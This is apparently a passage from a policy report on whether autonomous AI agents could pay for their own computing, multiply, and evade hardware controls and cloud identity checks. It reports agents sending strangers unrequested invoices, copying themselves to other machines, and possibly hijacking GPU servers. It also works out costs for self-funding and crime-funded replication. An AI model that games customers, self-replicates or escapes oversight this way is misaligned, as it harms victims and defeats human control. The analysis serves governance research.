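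The $200 is revenue, and how much of it was profit depends on the model. If each post had 1,000 words, the agent wrote about 2.7 million tokens. These would cost less than $2 with an inexpensive hosted model that charges $0.60 per million, $40 with K3 and $107 with Fable 5.2. Research, failed drafts and images would add to that. Qu and colleagues also mention MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model with a reported running cost of about $1 an hour. Running it around the clock for a week would cost $168, leaving $32 of the revenue.

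Small models write passable blog posts, so an agent could do this work on a rented gaming card. But the platform can close the account or stop paying for mass-produced text, and one good week doesn't show whether the earnings continued. People who try this and earn almost nothing rarely report it, so the typical result is probably well below $200.

AI agents' failures are better documented in trading. In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives on a real exchange and published their results. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. The other four, all leading American models, had lost between 31% and 63%. Together, the six models turned $60,000 into roughly $43,000.

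Nof1 supplied the money and the accounts, and the balances didn't include the cost of running the models. DeepSeek V3.1 is an open-weight model, so an agent could in principle have made that $500 on its own servers. But two winners out of six over such a short period could easily be luck, particularly since the traders could borrow to make larger bets. The profit also depended on Nof1's $10,000, since the same 5% return on $200 would have been only $10.

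Qu and colleagues mention users who had OpenClaw agents trade and freelance in 2026, but give no earnings for them. Such reports need careful reading, because a user who connects an agent to an existing brokerage account or a freelance profile with years of good reviews has already done the hardest part for it.

Agents have also raised money through donations. In spring 2025, the non-profit Sage gave four agents their own computers and a month to raise money for charity, and they collected about $2,000. Sage paid for the models, the public could follow the project online and offer advice, and donors knew the money would go to well-regarded charities. An agent asking for money to pay its own server bill might attract some curious donors, but a second or third such agent would probably attract fewer.

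### A business that never opened

Models have improved a lot since most of these experiments. In November, Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before local governments invited bids. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and prepared prices and a marketing plan.

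Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of business students. Fable estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. If success meant $20,000 a year and failure meant nothing, the business would average $4,000 to $8,000 a year before costs. But a model's estimate of its own prospects isn't strong evidence, and no customer saw an offer.

Mollick stopped the experiment before the launch, partly out of concern that the business would take people's money and give them poor service. Some systems the plan relied on didn't exist yet, and sales and marketing involve many steps that could go wrong. Mollick thought a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a serious attempt. An agent with a willing human partner is therefore much closer to earning a living than one without, and the pair may look like any other small business.

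The case also shows how much people's caution limits the evidence. The most capable agents are the least tested with real money, because their users have good reasons not to let them deal freely with customers. Records from 2025 probably understate what a current model could earn, but they still give a fair idea of the obstacles, since a better model also needs an account, a first customer and starting money.

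### Crime

Criminals earn far more than any of these agents did. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses from internet crime in the United States in 2024, and many victims never report a crime. The figure measures what victims lost, not what criminals kept, and police and banks recover some of the money. It also does not show how much an agent could take without human help, because the criminals were people, often working in organised groups. An agent that funded itself through crime would have more reason to host its own model, because the providers of closed models refuse many criminal requests and can ban the customer. The authorities would also have a much stronger reason to look for it than for an agent that sold charts.

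### Competition from customers and other agents

An agent may earn less next year than this year, even if it keeps its skills. The blog posts earned ten cents each when one agent wrote 2,000 of them. If a thousand agents did the same, they would compete for the same readers and advertising, and each post would earn less. A trading strategy has the same problem, because agents with the same model are likely to make similar trades and move the price against each other. Anyone with access to Fable 5.2 could copy the newsletter for equipment salespeople, since it relies on public documents.

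OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand for freelancers was shifting between kinds of work and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and took more hours. Clients are therefore still paying for outside help, at least in some fields, although they can use the same models themselves. They may be paying for someone who understands what they want, checks the result and takes responsibility for it. Agents did worst at these things in the tests by Epoch and the Center for AI Safety.

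An agent that runs its own open-weight model also has to compete with rivals that use better models. If the best open model could complete 16% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, as a four-month lag would suggest, a client with access to Fable 5.2 could get acceptable work two and a half times as often. The agent would have to charge less or find clients who can't or won't use a closed model. Some businesses avoid closed models to keep their data private, but they are unlikely to send that data to an anonymous freelancer.

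Good reviews and regular customers would protect an agent's income better than skill that anyone can rent, because they take time to build and belong to a particular account. An agent that survives shutdowns by moving to a new server under a new name would have to rebuild both each time.

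## Comparing running costs with earnings

An agent that has to find new customers after every move will have an irregular income, but its bills keep coming. Qu and colleagues give this condition for paying them:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Both sides cover the same period, such as a day or a week.

- Inference is the cost of running the model, in tokens or accelerator time.
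- Tools are outside services, such as search, email and data.
- Servers are the rented computers and storage that the agent's own program uses.
- Transaction fees are the cost of moving cryptocurrency.
- Failed attempts are the tokens and purchases that went into work nobody paid for.

These terms overlap, so it's easy to count an expense twice. Rent for accelerators could go under inference or servers, and a bill for all the agent's tokens already includes its failed attempts.

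Waste can be a large part of an agent's total costs. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models buy data and services, partly from simulated sellers who sometimes cheated. Nine models fell for a trap at least once, most often a repeat charge or a price above the list price. Claude Fable 5.2 wasted an estimated $21 of every $100 spent on tokens and purchases, and GPT-6 Luna wasted an estimated $70.80. Luna's output tokens cost an eightieth as much as Fable's, but an agent using Luna would lose some of that saving to bad purchases. Both models would probably waste less if the sellers were honest.

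### Costs that the condition leaves out

The condition leaves out the cost of buying hardware. Narahari (2026), in *B300 Rental Cost in 2026*, puts the price of one B300 at about $53,000, so eight would cost about $424,000 without the server. Featherless, a hosting company with a commercial interest in selling access to K3 instead, puts the cost of all the hardware at $740,000. That is almost a year's rent at late-November prices. An agent that owned such a machine would look very cheap to run unless its accounts spread the purchase price over the months of use.

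Idle time is also easy to miss if an agent estimates its costs from the price per token at full load.

Qu and colleagues mention reserves for bad periods but don't include them in the inequality. If an agent's income varies and the agent only breaks even on average, a bad period will eventually exhaust its savings. For example, if its monthly costs equal the price of one job, and jobs arrive at random at an average of one a month, it will have no income in 37% of months.

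Losing accounts also adds to the cost. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that had to live on a budget. One of them, sami, lists five attempts to find income in a blog post, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife). One writing platform banned the account after about 30 days of regular posts, another suspended it, and a third limited how much it could post. One job market for agents rejected every bid, and another produced no jobs. Sami reports spending $30 a day, so the 30 days before the ban cost up to $900.

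These figures may be unreliable because a model wrote them. The $2,370 is 79 days at $30 a day, but Masumori and colleagues report an allowance of $15 a day from May.

### Three worked cases

The totals below are this report's own calculations from the prices already given. They assume each agent attempts the 100-step job from the earlier token-cost example 20 times a day. Each attempt uses 200,000 tokens of new input, 50,000 of output and 12.4 million of reread text. Tools, ordinary server space and payment fees cost $150 a month per agent, and a month has 730 hours.

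That makes about 250 million input tokens a day, which is realistic for a busy agent. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent in charge of a small phone app used 320.7 million in 24 hours.

In this case, a small model with 30 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, runs on an owned gaming card. The card costs $5,000 and the rest of the computer $2,200, spread over three years. The computer draws 700 watts day and night, at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. The card probably can't hold the full record of such a long job, so the agent has to summarise older parts.

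$200 (hardware) + $102 (electricity) + $150 = $452 a month

Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for new input on Kimi K3, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output, according to SemiAnalysis. Willison (2026) found seven providers selling K3 through OpenRouter at release, most at the same input and output prices. Switching hosts would therefore keep the agent running but rarely save it money.

$0.60 (new input) + $3.71 (rereading) + $0.75 (output) = $5.06 per attempt

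Twenty attempts a day come to $3,080 a month, or $3,230 with the other costs.

**Kimi K3 on a rented server.** Eight B300s at the late-November price cost $63,364 a month, however little the agent uses them.

| Set-up | Monthly cost | Revenue needed per day | Ability obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model on an owned gaming card | $452 | $15 | 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models on tests, probably more in agent work |
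| K3 paid per token | $3,230 | $106 | About four months behind, the average for open models |
| K3 on a rented server, one agent | $63,514 | $2,088 | Same as above |
| K3 on a rented server, each of 16 agents | $4,110 | $135 | Same as above |

The 16 agents in the last row are about as many as the server could handle. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* reports that each B300 processed 6,083 tokens per second, counting both input and output, in a test of coding agents where every user got 50 tokens per second. Eight B300s would process 4.2 billion tokens a day at that rate, and each agent here needs about 250 million. This assumes the test had a similar mix of new, reread and written text.

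Running K3 on a rented server therefore costs 20 times as much as buying tokens with one agent, and about a quarter more with 16. The difference depends on the rent. In October, Thunder Compute listed on-demand B300s at $7.10 to $17.80 an hour. At the lowest of these prices, renting would match the cost of buying tokens with 14 busy agents. At the late-November price it would take 21, more than the server could handle.

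One agent earned $200 from a week of blog posts, or about $29 a day. That would cover the running cost of the gaming card, but not of any of the K3 set-ups.

### Success rates, longer jobs and idle time

Customers pay only for attempts that succeed, so the price an agent must charge depends heavily on its success rate. This table shows the average price per paid job at which each set-up breaks even.

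| Attempts that earn money | Gaming card | K3 per token | K3 server, 16 agents | K3 server, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.49 | $10.60 | $13.50 | $209 |
| 10% | $7.40 | $53 | $68 | $1,044 |
| 1% | $74 | $531 | $676 | $10,440 |

An attempt with K3 at token prices costs about seven times as much as one with the small model on the gaming card. For simple work that both models can do, the small model is the better choice. K3 is worth its price only if it succeeds at least seven times as often or can do jobs that pay much more. For example, a small model that succeeds 1% of the time costs $74 per completed job, while K3 at 10% costs $53.

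Doubling the job to 200 steps raises the token bill from $5.06 to $17.63 per attempt, because the agent rereads much more. On the gaming card, the job takes longer but the monthly bill stays the same. The rented server would have room for only four agents instead of 16, and each would need to earn $526 a day.

An agent can save some money by accepting slower replies. The hosting company Doubleword sells a slower K3 service at a lower price, which would reduce the cost of a 100-step attempt to $3.72. Its batch service charges half the normal price for input but can take up to 24 hours to reply. Because each step depends on the one before, a 100-step job could take 100 days on the batch service. Switching to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which costs a third less than K3, is more practical. If its cached input is cheaper by the same proportion, the required revenue falls from $106 to about $72 a day.

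Idle time matters most for rented hardware. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven leading models were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Nearly all chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. On the K3 server, 40 idle hours would cost $3,472.

The set-up a self-funding agent can most easily afford runs the model least likely to earn money. Running K3 on its own server gives the agent a better model, and no token seller can cut off its access, but it then needs enough paid work for about 16 agents, together earning $2,162 a day.

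One option in between is a dedicated deployment of GLM 5.2, a smaller open-weight model, which Featherless describes running on four AMD accelerators for $7,592 a month, about an eighth of the K3 server's rent. A few agents sharing it would together need about $250 a day, plus the cost of tools, and Featherless could still end the contract. GLM 5.2's successor, GLM 5.3, beat K3 on one programming test, so an agent that sells code might lose little by choosing the smaller model.

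### What happened when agents had bills to pay

The OpenLife agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and an agent that used it up would stop. None earned enough to keep going, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day, which happens to equal the gaming card's daily cost. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by the agent sami, which Masumori and colleagues count as the first income any agent earned on its own. Five of the six agents used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The sixth ran Gemma 4 26B locally, a model about the same size as the one in the gaming-card case.

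Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents, which were poor at sustained work of their own choosing, and an internet that requires phone numbers and proof of being human. But the agents weren't devoted to profit, and one composed more than a thousand pieces of music. An agent built to make money might do better.

The seven agents at Bottleneck Labs had that goal, but over three days they earned nothing from customers and spent about $2,800 on tokens and $360 on purchases. Each agent used at least $133 a day in tokens, somewhat more than the K3 case assumes, and at least $17 a day in purchases, so $150 a month for tools is low. The agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. One sent strangers invoices totalling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered, and the experimenters cancelled the invoices. Three days is too short for most honest businesses to find customers, and the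 experimenters stopped two of the agents early, so their lack of earnings is weak evidence of what they might earn in a year.

A platform called iLands keeps far more agents running, at a much lower cost. Smith (2026) posted a statement from the platform's founder, who counts more than 27,000 agents. New agents start with credits worth $3 to $10 and use about 23 cents' worth a day, so the credits last two to six weeks. Agents can earn more by selling services, but the company pays much of the computing cost itself. At least six of them contacted Smith within two days looking for freelance work. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes the agents as doing useless tasks and then begging for money. Thousands of agents can evidently keep running while somebody subsidises them, but there is little sign that customers would pay enough to replace the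 subsidy.

### Competition for hardware and customers

More generally, sceptics doubt that agents could support themselves because they would have to compete with established firms for accelerators and customers, and those firms have better models and lower costs.

A large cloud company could sell tokens for less than the agent pays to produce them and still make a good profit. SemiAnalysis calculates that K3 on B300s costs $0.10 per million tokens of input and output combined, using the hardware costs of the largest cloud companies, which implies about $2 per GPU-hour. At the $10.85 per GPU-hour that EconoTimes reports for late November, the same million tokens cost $0.50. Moonshot charges $0.40 per million for the mix of tokens in the worked example.

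The agent might not get the hardware at any price it could pay. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported in September that GPU supply had "gone to zero". During the shortage early in the year, customers who already had on-demand machines refused to give them up even as prices rose, according to SemiAnalysis. A new customer with no history and an unusual payment method is unlikely to get priority.

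Better models also make each finished job cheaper because they fail less often. An attempt at the 100-step job costs about $7 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $5.06 with K3, whose tokens are cheaper. If Fable succeeded 41% of the time, as it did on the Remote Labor Index, a finished job would cost $17. If K3 succeeded 16% of the time, which is a guess based on a four-month lag, a finished job would cost $32.

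Agents can also sell to other agents for cryptocurrency, which doesn't require a bank account, but that market is tiny. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* found 96,056 services with measurable use in early December. Calls to them over 30 days were worth $74,931 at list price, or an average of 78 cents per service, though actual receipts may differ. The whole sum would support 23 agents using K3 at token prices.

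The simplest of three replies to this argument is that an agent needs no wage. A person whose online business makes $200 a month will probably close it and find a better job. An agent has no such alternative and could keep running for years with a surplus of one dollar, so it can take work that pays too little for a human freelancer. It has no advantage over a firm that has automated the same work, however, since that firm pays no wage per job either.

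Qu and colleagues add that one narrow kind of work, or a few profitable weeks a year, may be enough to sustain an agent. This is most convincing for an agent that buys tokens, because it can store its files very cheaply while it waits for profitable work. An agent that depends on its own K3 server would have to find an available server each time it restarted.

The third reply is that an agent may use hardware it doesn't pay for. On a hijacked gaming computer, its only costs would be about $5 a day for tools. Hijacking a K3 server would save it $2,083 a day in rent. Nanos and colleagues quote a warning from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that smaller GPU clouds have weak security and that rogue agents will try to take one over to run more copies. For such an agent, staying unnoticed matters more than breaking even. Accelerators are so scarce that a cloud company has good reason to notice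 when eight of them bring in no money.

Competition is therefore a good reason to expect that agents doing legitimate work will make little profit, especially if they rent large servers. It is a weaker reason to expect that none will earn enough to keep running, and it hardly applies to agents that steal their computing power.

### Surviving and growing

An agent that covers its costs and keeps a reserve can survive. To grow in number, it must also meet the condition from Qu and colleagues that new copies start faster than others shut the old ones down. Its surplus limits how fast it can pay for new copies:

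months to fund a second copy = start-up money ÷ monthly profit

Suppose the agent that buys K3 by the token gives each new copy one month's costs, or $3,230, to start with. If the agent's revenue is 10% above its costs, it earns a profit of $323 a month and needs ten months to fund a second copy. If its revenue is 50% above its costs, it needs two months.

To replace itself, the average copy must last long enough to fund another. If hosts and token sellers shut copies down after six months on average, agents with a 10% surplus will die out, while those with a 50% surplus can multiply. Without shutdowns, growing from one copy to about a thousand takes ten doublings, which would take more than eight years with a 10% surplus and 20 months with a 50% surplus. Both figures assume that each copy earns as much as the first, although the copies would compete for customers.

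An agent can expand faster by renting hardware than by buying it. Suppose an agent on a gaming card keeps earning the $29 a day from blog posts, a figure that comes from one good week. If it owns the computer, it has $617 a month left after electricity and tools, and needs a year to buy a second computer and pay its first month's bills. If it rents the card at the median price of $526 a month, it has $193 left each month but needs only $676 for a second copy, which takes three and a half months to save. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists one RTX 5090 at 13.8 cents an hour, or about $101 a month. At that price, the agent could fund a copy in 12 days, but few such offers exist.

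For 16 agents sharing a K3 server, adding a second server and 16 more agents would take $65,764 to cover the first month's bills. If the original agents earned 10% more than their running costs, saving that sum would again take ten months, and a single server shutdown in that time would stop all 16. A successful theft could supply the whole sum in a day, so growth funded by crime could be faster.

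An agent could also start each copy with less money. $3,230 pays for running one copy for a month or 30 copies for a day. Starting 30 creates copies faster, but nearly all would run out of money before they found a customer.

Even a month may not be enough, since the first OpenLife agent to make a sale on its own took 85 days to do so. If a new K3 copy took as long, it would need about $9,000 before its first income, and an agent with a 10% surplus would take 28 months to save that much.

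## Whether control of computing hardware still limits AI agents

How long a copy of an agent lasts depends partly on whether anyone can find its hardware and switch it off. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made a detailed case for governing AI through its hardware. They compare chips with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy once they are public, and name four properties that make chips easier to control:

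- Detectability. Large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in big buildings with big power supplies. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts.
- Excludability. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it.
- Quantifiability. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory.
- Concentrated supply. In 2020, the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers. It depends on machines that only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, can build.

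Sastry and colleagues, who advocate hardware control, apply this argument mainly to training. They concede that a single copy of a model needs so little hardware that authorities would find it extremely difficult to tell which computers it runs on. They see this as a reason to regulate the development of dangerous models, before copies exist. They also recommend exempting small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy.

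### Training, serving and running a single copy

The four properties hold to very different degrees for different uses of a model.

| Property | Training a frontier model | Serving millions of copies | One copy of Kimi K3 | A small model at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Yes | Yes, though the work can be spread over many sites | Hardly | No |
| Excludable | Yes | Yes | Only by each owner, for its own machines | Only by seizing the computer |
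| Quantifiable | Yes | Yes, with the right measure | Yes, but the amount is tiny | Yes, but the amount is tiny |
| Concentrated supply | Yes | Yes | For new chips, but not for those already sold | Hardly, since shops sell the cards to anyone |

Training is the easiest case for hardware control. Based on Sastry and colleagues' figures for power use, 100,000 H100s would draw more than 125 megawatts, and the world had only about 140 data centres of that class in 2023. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models run in it. For that, the owner would have to monitor its customers and report on them.

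A single copy of K3 is much harder to find. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues thought that one copy of a frontier model might need a few dozen chips, but K3 runs on eight. It also runs on 16 small desktop computers that together draw about as much power as a heater. Owners can refuse to host it only on their own machines. The owner of a hijacked machine can easily remove the intruder, but has to notice it first. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in test networks have copied open-weight models to other machines.

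Counting chips works for both training and inference, but regulators must also choose which chip specifications to measure. Newer chips have improved much more at inference than at arithmetic, so the same limit on operations per second would allow ten times as much inference on GB300s as on H100s. Regulators could avoid this by also measuring memory and link speed, since both are published specifications.

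Because the supply of AI chips is concentrated, governments have power over chips that have not yet been made. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it kept tripling each year, chips sold before a new tracking rule would make up only a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. But those older chips would still work, and eight recent ones are enough to run K3.

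Huawei provides a second supply chain for AI chips. By April 2026, it was supplying more AI computing power in China than Nvidia, measured by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI. But Huawei is still far behind in scale. Its data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Who owns the chips

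Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total. That implies a world total of about 20 million, of which some 5.8 million belonged to owners other than those five companies. The smallest server that can run K3 has eight B300s, which are worth about 20 H100s by arithmetic speed, so the 5.8 million equals roughly 290,000 of these servers. Much of this hardware is older chips that would run K3 badly or not at all, but a rule that only the five largest owners followed would still leave a great deal of hardware uncovered.

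Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the most important of the other owners are probably the neoclouds, which include CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and at least dozens more. CoreWeave alone has 850 megawatts of active data centres. The rest includes national laboratories, companies that want to keep their data in-house, and projects backed by governments outside the United States. These government-backed projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although private companies seem to own most of the chips.

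Companies often use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, and Microsoft rents some from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 31% of the world total. The other 69% went to everything else, from choosing advertisements to running models for thousands of smaller firms, so a host would not find it odd for an unfamiliar customer to run a language model around the clock.

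American export controls show how well a government can keep AI chips from particular buyers. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. K3's files fit on 24 H100s, so 100,000 such chips could hold about 4,000 copies. The smugglers were people with rich customers, however, so they are a poor guide to what an AI agent could obtain on its own. The controls also still held back computing on a national scale, since Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to close the gap with American companies.

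### The dispute over denying hardware to one agent

Some researchers think control of hardware no longer does much to limit AI agents. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models make such control partly obsolete because people no longer depend on a few cloud companies to run them. Qu and colleagues hold a similar view about self-funding agents.

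Others in AI safety doubt that even a determined effort by the United States and its allies could keep hardware from an agent with money and roughly human skills. So many GPUs are already in private hands, in so many countries, that one country with lax rules might be enough to supply such an agent. The same people don't expect these agents to obtain a large share of the world's chips, however, and they expect the agents' position to get worse as manufacturers and governments handle new production more carefully.

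Their critics answer that theft may be hard to stop, but preventing agents from buying computing power with the proceeds should be much easier. Frontier models are becoming too large for ordinary servers, so an agent would need several large machines, and few customers rent those. The more work a group of agents does, the more traces it leaves. And if governments could agree to slow down AI development as a whole, they could presumably also agree to cut off a few rogue customers.

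The point about size is weaker than it looks, because the large open models that MiniMax and Mistral have announced since K3 are no bigger than K3, and a larger model can be split between servers. If a model of 10 trillion parameters passed 32 kilobytes per token from one server to the next, an ordinary data-centre connection of 1 gigabyte per second could carry about 30,000 tokens per second, more than enough for a group of agents.

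The host can see a large rental, since a K3 server costs over $60,000 a month at late-November prices. But it has little reason to ask questions while the customer pays, and it may have no duty to tell anyone. On present evidence, a capable agent with money or a human partner could probably find hardware for one copy, though it is much less clear that it could find enough for many.

### One copy or thousands

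A single slow copy of an AI model can keep running, look for money and wait for a better opportunity, but it can do only a limited amount of work each day. Much of the harm people fear from runaway AI depends on thousands of fast copies working together. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it.

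The table shows roughly what different numbers of K3 agents would need. It assumes 16 busy agents per server of eight B300s, rent at the late-November price, and the power use per unit of computing that Epoch AI's figures imply for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

| Busy K3 agents | B300s | Share of world AI computing power, end of 2025 | Power | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.0001% | 22 kilowatts | $63,000 |
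| 1,000 | 504 | 0.006% | 1.4 megawatts | $4 million |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 0.6% | 140 megawatts | $396 million |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 6% | 1.4 gigawatts | $4 billion |

A million agents would need about as much computing power as Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and it is hard to imagine anyone assembling that much unnoticed. A hundred thousand agents would fill a large data centre, though not one of the very largest. At these sizes, Sastry and colleagues' argument applies to inference as well as training.

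A thousand agents would need about 500 accelerators, which a well-funded start-up might rent, and their power use wouldn't stand out. Lack of money would probably stop them first, since they would have to earn more than $4 million a month. A shortage of accelerators would also hinder them, since even 64 older ones were hard to find early in 2026. But the shortage and high rents are market conditions, and both could ease without any government action.

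Small models avoid these limits almost entirely. A thousand agents could run on a thousand gaming computers, none of which would appear in a register of data-centre chips. Such agents would be slower and less capable, so a count of copies is of little use unless one also knows which model they run.

Limits on hardware offer little protection against an agent that needs to succeed only once, because some harms don't require many copies of a model. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a new pathogen, since the design could spread widely after the model had been switched off. Computer attacks are similar, and GLM 5.3, which built working attacks in Epoch's tests, needs far less hardware than K3.

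### Agents that use more computing per task

The table assumes that each agent uses K3 in the ordinary way, but a model can often do better by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, which takes more inference per task. Ord examined what would happen if AI progress came mainly from this extra inference instead of larger training runs. If each task took 100 times as much inference, the same chips could run only 1% as many copies. Open weights would become less dangerous, because whoever downloaded them would have to pay for the extra inference. Stealing the weights of a closed model would be less worthwhile for the same reason.

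Ord gives a rule of thumb for the trade-off, counting in powers of ten:

effective computing = training + 0.7 × inference

To match a model trained with ten times as much computing power, a weaker model would therefore need 10^(1 ÷ 0.7), or about 27, times as much inference. With K3, a server that normally supports 16 busy agents could not support even one, and a thousand agents would need about 13,500 accelerators instead of 500. The rule is rough, and the gains eventually level off, but it suggests that agents making up for a weaker model this way would be much easier to notice.

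*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that if a smaller model can imitate a larger one by using more inference, the gap between open and closed models shrinks, and malicious users can turn to open models instead of trying to bypass the safeguards on closed ones. But in June, Epoch AI reported that its researchers Emberson and Edwards had found that the average gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

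The two arguments apply to different situations. Spending 27 times as much is affordable for one important task, such as finding a flaw in a widely used program, but not for everything a thousand agents do all day. More inference per task therefore makes a lone agent somewhat more dangerous and a large population of agents harder to sustain.

The protection Ord describes may also be temporary. If the cost of a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, that decline would offset a hundredfold increase in inference in two to three years. Ord also considers that developers might use the extra inference during training and teach the results to the next model. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that, by the end of training, played at about the level of a human professional without searching ahead. A language model trained this way would be cheap to run,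 and hardware would limit the number of copies no more than it does today.

Ord's other points suggest that hardware controls would limit an agent less. Inference doesn't need one huge site, so watching the largest data centres would reveal less. Rules based on training compute would also miss more, because extra inference can make up for less training. By the rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with nearly 10^27. The thresholds already look too high. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a third of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and far below the former American threshold of 10^26.

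Ansari rated 20 measures that apply to inference itself, such as monitoring use and verifying which model a company is running. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already use commercially. However, they work only if whoever runs the model cooperates. When an agent runs its own copy, the operator is the agent or an accomplice. The only remaining controls are then those of the company renting out the server, and these don't exist if the copy runs on a home computer.

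### Identity checks for renting computing power

A host can refuse a customer on a blacklist only if it knows who the customer is. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government should require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check their customers. Such checks suit training, where a few large customers rent clusters for months, better than inference, which involves far more customers and much smaller orders, many placed automatically by software.

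The United States has proposed such checks but hasn't put them into force. Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) describes a draft rule from January 2024 that would make American providers of computing infrastructure verify the identity of foreign customers. According to the National Law Review, the rule would apply to all American providers, regardless of size, and to their foreign resellers. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) responds to the proposal on behalf of a trade group whose members are mostly small or medium-sized companies.

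The draft's two parts treat inference differently. The identity checks would apply to renting a server for any purpose, including running K3. The duty to report customers would cover only foreign persons training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that a provider couldn't escape this duty by choosing not to find out what its customers were doing. But an agent that downloads finished weights trains nothing, so nobody would have to report it. Both parts concern foreign persons, a category written for people and companies rather than AI agents.

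AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an AI policy database, lists the rule as not enacted in a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 guide from a company with an interest in the subject, says the final version is still awaited. It also says that American export licences for advanced chips now require identity checks on customers. Those checks apply to chips exported under licence, not to servers in the United States.

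Congress is considering a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act. American export law restricts selling advanced chips to certain countries but, according to the Office of Senator McCormick (2025), doesn't explicitly address using them over the internet. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power isn't an export.

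The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the bill would let the government restrict remote access to an item when its use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill went to the Senate's banking committee, according to Latham & Watkins, and was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

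The bill's supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips. The bill could also cover inference, since it concerns access to the chips for any use. However, it would only give the government the power to restrict access, and wouldn't by itself require a small host to identify every customer.

The European Union's AI Act puts its extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari found nothing in its threshold rules that applies to inference. The Act also doesn't require companies that rent out servers, large or small, to verify their customers' identities, so an agent that rents a server to run downloaded weights doesn't trigger an identity check under the Act. A European host may still check identities to prevent fraud or comply with sanctions.

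None of these measures would affect somebody who runs a downloaded model on a computer at home. For rented servers, the American draft would at least give investigators a name to start from, even if the name belonged to an accomplice or a victim of identity theft. VOVE ID's guide says that providers would get a year to comply after the final rule is published, so if the Commerce Department issued it this month, the checks wouldn't be compulsory until December 2027.
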